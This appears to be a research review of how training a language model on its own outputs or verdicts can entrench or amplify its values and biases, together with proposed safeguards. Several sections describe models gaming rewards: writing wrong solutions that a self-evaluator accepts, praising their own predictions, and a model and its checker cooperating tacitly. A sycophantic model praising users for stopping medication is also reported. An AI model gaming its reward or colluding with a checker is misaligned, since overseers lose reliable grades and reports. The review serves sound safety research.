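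In practice, training doesn't always reinforce a model's first answer. When He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding confident text, 22 runs strengthened the model's initial tendency, right or wrong, and three changed whether its answer was correct. They see more promise in rewards from outside the model, such as those based on running a program or checking a formal proof, which don't become less reliable as the model changes.

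### The part that chance plays

The assumption that the majority stays the same is reasonable only for large samples. If a model takes position A in 55% of its answers, a vote among 11 of them will go to B about 37% of the time. With 101 answers the figure is about 16%, and with 1,001 it is below 0.1%. A developer who samples only a few answers to each prompt could easily reward the position the model takes less often.

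On a single prompt, one such mistake could put B in the lead, and later rounds would amplify that lead. Mistakes on different prompts partly cancel out if the model learns one general position from all of them. They won't cancel out if a batch contains few prompts about the value in question, which is likely when most training is on code or mathematics.

The loop would then entrench whichever position chance favored in the first few rounds, instead of the model's original lean. Two copies of the same model, trained in the same way on different random samples, could end up with opposite positions. An experimenter would need several runs from each starting position to distinguish the effect of chance from real dependence on the starting point. If models that start at 55% end at A only slightly more often than models that start at 45%, the final position depends mostly on chance.

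### When a developer wants a position to last

A tipping point protects good positions as well as bad ones. A developer who has trained a model to be honest wants it to stay honest through later training. In the toy model, a model with a strong lean towards honesty would resist a flawed rubric that slightly rewarded flattery, and each round would make it more resistant.

This is a good reason not to treat persistence as a fault in itself. But the loop also protects any other position familiar to the judge, including ones nobody chose or examined. It could preserve honesty along with an accidental leaning for or against euthanasia. If people later changed their minds about what the model should value, or found that they had misjudged it, that protection would make the model's values harder to correct.

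The case for letting a position persist is therefore much stronger when someone has checked it and has reason to endorse it. Amplifying it needs further justification, because a developer who is content with a model that presents both sides about equally has no reason to want 98% of its answers on one side. Restarting from the original model comes closer to what that developer wants, but it also preserves any position the original model acquired by accident. The best time to look for such positions is before the first round, while a weak outside signal can still change them.

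## What repeated training on a model's own outputs has done

A direct test of the entrenchment argument would start with copies of a model that have different values, let each copy judge its own answers, train it on those verdicts, and repeat. No published experiment appears to have done all of this. Several have done part of it, but some never update the model's weights, others don't use a model as the judge, and most don't measure values.

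### Ten rounds of revision

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models revise their own work using their own criticism. In the main task, a model translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese or Armenian. It scored its translation and listed the errors, then wrote and scored a new version. The new version replaced the old one only if the model gave it a higher score. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, and the tasks (translation, writing with required words, and mathematics) did not involve values.

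A perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error costs 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. The measure of bias is

bias = average of (model's score − true score)

After two revisions, GPT-4 gave one of its translations a perfect score of 0. The original said that some mice no longer had diabetes, but the translation said that healthy rats were developing it. A human scored the translation −11, so it contributed 11 points of bias.

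A graduate student marked samples of the Yoruba translations from before the first revision and after the tenth. By these marks, bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 for GPT-4, from 9.62 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The translations became more fluent but no more accurate.

Some of this growth follows from the rule for accepting revisions. Suppose a judge doesn't favour any author's text but makes random errors. A revision that happens to score too high replaces the old version, while one that scores too low is discarded. After ten rounds, the surviving score will usually be too high. Running the same procedure with an equally accurate outside judge would show how much of the growth comes from self-preference.

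The same problem affects the paper's claim that bias grows in self-rewarding training. Xu and colleagues tested only the selection step, in which a model writes several translations and picks the one it scores highest. Going from one candidate to 32 raised the bias from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeekMoE, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 8.75 to 20.9 for Llama 2. If 32 candidates were equally good and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's score would be about 10 points too high by chance. They did not train a model on the selected translations, although Roe and colleagues later cite the study as evidence about training.

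A smaller test gives better evidence of self-preference. GPT-4 and Gemini initially underrated translations by an outside system, Madlad400. The researchers then had the models paraphrase these translations, with no selection among versions. The paraphrases were worse, but the models judged them to be better, so their bias rose.

Larger model size and outside feedback both reduced the bias. In the largest version of Llama 2, the bias levelled off after the fifth round, while in the two smaller versions it kept growing. Feedback from an outside model, InstructScore, lowered the bias of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini and improved their translations. But InstructScore had access to a correct translation, so the result doesn't show that an outside judge would help if it had no more information than the model it was judging.

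### Imitation without a judge

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) updated a model's weights and measured its political leaning, but did not use a judge. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 US news articles, one third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The resulting model wrote 1,518 articles, which became the training data for the next model, and so on for ten generations. A classifier labelled the leaning of each article.

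Before this training, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. Training on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and it reached 67.6% by the sixth generation before levelling off. When the researchers started from centrist articles alone, the model became increasingly centrist. Which leaning grew therefore depended on the first training data, even though no judge favoured either outcome.

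Deterministic generation may explain this. The models wrote without the random choice of tokens that normally lets less likely continuations appear. A slight lean in a model's probabilities can then become a strong lean in its articles, and the next model trains on those articles.

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* treats successive models like generations of people passing on a culture. According to Roe and colleagues, the paper proves that a bias in the first model must grow under repeated training, and tests this on a bias in the length of answers. In their own experiments on newer and larger models, Roe and colleagues found that bias usually did not grow.

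Roe and colleagues seeded each model with one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment", which took the form of reckless financial advice. They then trained each new model on the previous model's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100, but the scores weren't used in training. A trait counted as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's score in the fourth round or later.

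In the first of three training methods, each model answered requests for advice, and the next model was trained to imitate those answers. Every new model started from the original weights. Traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough examples, the bliss trait lasted for 20 rounds without growing. Faith in luck grew in a run with 24 seed examples, but in a run with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

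The researchers also repeated the settings in which traits had grown. When they reused the same seeded model with new random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seeded model, the trait grew in only one of 170 runs. Amplification is probably less fragile than this second result implies, because some retrained models never acquired the trait properly and had little to amplify.

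The second method replaced chat answers with free-form documents, to imitate model-written text entering pretraining data. Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs. In the examples that Roe and colleagues examined most closely, the trait grew with 30 documents per round but persisted or faded with 50.

### When the newest model always wins

The third method was DPO, which the researchers tested with four of the traits. In each round, they used the latest model's answers as the chosen ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. No judge compared them, so the effect was the same as if the latest model had judged each pair and always preferred its own answer, whatever it contained.

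When each round continued from the previous round's weights, traits grew across a wide range of settings. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. When each round restarted from the original model, traits mostly stayed the same, as in the toy model. In the strongest exception, which used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, growth stopped after the second round.

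A further test helps to separate two possible causes, since Roe and colleagues also tried document training without restarting.

| Training method | Restarts each round | Continues from the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the latest model's documents | Growth in 12 of 270 runs | No growth found |
| DPO preferring the latest model's answers | Little or no growth | Growth in most settings |

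Reliable growth required both continuing from the last round's weights and preferring the latest model's answers. The result for continual document training is the least certain in the table because it comes from only one model.

These results don't transfer directly to a self-judging loop, where both answers come from the same model and a flat bonus for the judge's own text cancels out. Roe and colleagues compared answers from two different models, so the bonus had its full effect. For a trait such as blissfulness to grow the same way in a self-judging loop, the judge would have to keep picking the more blissful of the model's two answers.

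In a variant closer to that situation, the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original, so the two sources were much more alike. Traits still grew reliably, even though their scores in the early rounds were very close to the original model's. Differences too small to measure can therefore add up if training rewards them every time. A real judge would miss many of these differences and sometimes prefer the opposite answer, so any growth would probably be slower.

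### Whether incoherence stops the growth

Amplification often made the text less coherent. In one run, the model that expressed faith in luck eventually produced almost nothing but emojis, and models that expressed hopelessness kept repeating "I'm sorry". A developer would notice this and discard the model, so Roe and colleagues describe the loss of coherence as a natural deterrent.

Text quality is a weak sign of whether repeated training is amplifying a model's traits. Under continual DPO, coherence scores stayed fairly high while traits grew, although sentences became very short by the fourth round. Some sycophantic models trained by imitation stayed fluent on the surface while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication. Wang and colleagues found that political bias kept growing even when they controlled the decline in text quality, and that changes in bias and quality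 were linked to largely different neurons.

Several of the traits that Roe and colleagues studied are partly ways of writing, so an extreme version distorts the prose. But a model could go from arguing for legal euthanasia in 55% of its answers on the subject to 99% without writing any worse.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In self-reward experiments, the model's own outputs or verdicts determine its reward and training updates its weights, a combination the trait experiments lack. But most self-reward experiments concern mathematics and reasoning and don't measure values.

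*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for answers that matched the majority of its own attempts. After enough training, the reward jumped while accuracy on new problems collapsed. A model can reliably earn this reward by giving the same answer to every question, because its attempts then always match.

In the proof by He and colleagues, described earlier, the model settles on its initial majority answer to each question, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. Both proofs treat each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one can change its answers to others. A loop that collapses in this way would replace the model's first view of euthanasia with whatever reply is easiest to repeat.

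In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator gave favourable answers to questions about its solutions. In one set-up, the model evaluated its own solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping training early also avoided it, but left the weakness in place.

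*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a related problem in a larger system. Its developers trained a model to predict how an agent's environment would respond, with a judge supplying much of the reward, and the model learned to praise its own predictions. The developers' remedies included basing part of the reward on a rule-based check that praise could not influence.

Another remedy is to give rare answers a bonus reward, so that the majority doesn't eliminate them. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies this in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. A fixed bonus prevented collapse when added before this division but not after it. A likely reason is that the division magnifies small differences in reward when nearly all the answers agree. A bonus added earlier is magnified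 along with the reward for agreement, while one added later stays the same size and is outweighed.

### Which stage of training sets a model's values

If later training easily replaced a model's first values, the loop would have little to entrench. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) measured the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout training, using 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

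Stances changed quickly at this stage. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised its support for immigration by 0.15. Both datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

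The next stage, training on preferences from two popular datasets, had less effect. The chosen and rejected answers usually expressed similar values and differed mostly in style. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting changes minimal, but that understates some of them. One algorithm raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.27, a larger shift than training on Alpaca had caused in the small model's stance on immigration.

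The researchers then created pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with DPO strongly amplified a stance the model already favoured, but moved the model only part of the way when the labels favoured the opposite stance. The entrenchment argument depends on this kind of asymmetry, although here the researchers chose the winning answers instead of having a model judge its own.

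Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how hard it is to undo a model's lean toward one group's answers. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They used supervised fine-tuning on different mixtures of these answers to produce eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each version further on a new mixture.

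A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought all eleven versions back to balance. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started, and correcting an extreme lean required a clear majority of answers from the other side. For some starting points, training that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture. GRPO trains on the model's own samples, so it can't reward an answer the model never gives.

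A model's history also affected how easily its answers changed later. Among models that leaned Republican after two stages, one method of altering the weights flipped 36% of answers in those that had been neutral after the first stage and 20% in those that had already leaned Republican. However, Liu and colleagues grouped together every model below a fixed cutoff, so the models that leaned Republican from the start may have ended up with a stronger lean, which alone could explain the difference.

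Values can also spread through data that never mentions them. Other models that learned from the Llama models' answers to ordinary tasks, which included no opinion questions, picked up the same leanings. Removing prompts about a value position may therefore not keep it out of the next round of training.

### A loop that runs through users

Human feedback could correct a model's drift, but people may have learned some of their views from the model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse a group of users who consult one model, which in turn learns from them. Each side treats the other's opinion as independent evidence, so the same evidence gets counted repeatedly. In their mathematical model, the group settles on a false belief if

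number of users × model's trust in users × users' trust in model > 1

where a trust of 1 means giving the other side's view as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, a trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough.

In records of real conversations, Qiu and colleagues found lasting drops, but also some increases, in the diversity of users' messages after new GPT versions came out. Users may have changed what they used the model for, so the drops are weak evidence that their beliefs converged. It is more certain that feedback from a model's regular users is not fully independent of the model.

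### Safeguards for the training loop

Restarting each round from the original model has the most direct support, because it largely stopped traits from growing even when the newest model's answers always won. But each restart loses what the model learned in the previous round, except what the new training data conveys.

Fixed data from outside the loop can correct a bias in the original model, whereas restarting from that model preserves it. The best evidence is the second round of supervised fine-tuning by Liu and colleagues, which worked from every starting point. Roe and colleagues suggest adding such rounds, with a fixed and carefully chosen dataset, to a DPO loop, but they did not test this.

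The outside data must be balanced. Wang and colleagues kept some of the original articles in every generation's training data, which controlled the growth of political bias when the articles were balanced but failed when they were all centrist. The first version of their paper reported only that the method worked. The balance also has to be fairly exact, because Liu and colleagues found that models answering directly exaggerate an imbalance in their training data. If 60% of the answers in the training data take one side, the model can take that side more than 60% of the time.

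In mathematics, a few correct answers can keep a model accurate as it trains repeatedly on its own outputs. Contested value questions have no agreed answers to use this way, so someone has to decide what mixture of positions the data should contain, and that decision shapes the model.

The case for training with a separate judge is weaker. InstructScore helped in the translation experiment, but it had access to the correct translation. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that even a separate checker model is not enough, because the two models tend to start cooperating tacitly. It proposes having an environment select the outputs instead, which can work for code but not for contested value questions. A judge from another developer, or even a whole panel of judges, might also share the model's preferences.

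A slightly modified version of the continual DPO experiment could test this safeguard. Researchers could start models with opposite value positions, draw both candidate answers from the latest model, and have a judge choose between them. The judge would be the latest model in some runs, a frozen copy of the original model in others, and an unrelated model in the rest. If the positions grew stronger only when the latest model judged, changing the judge would be worthwhile.
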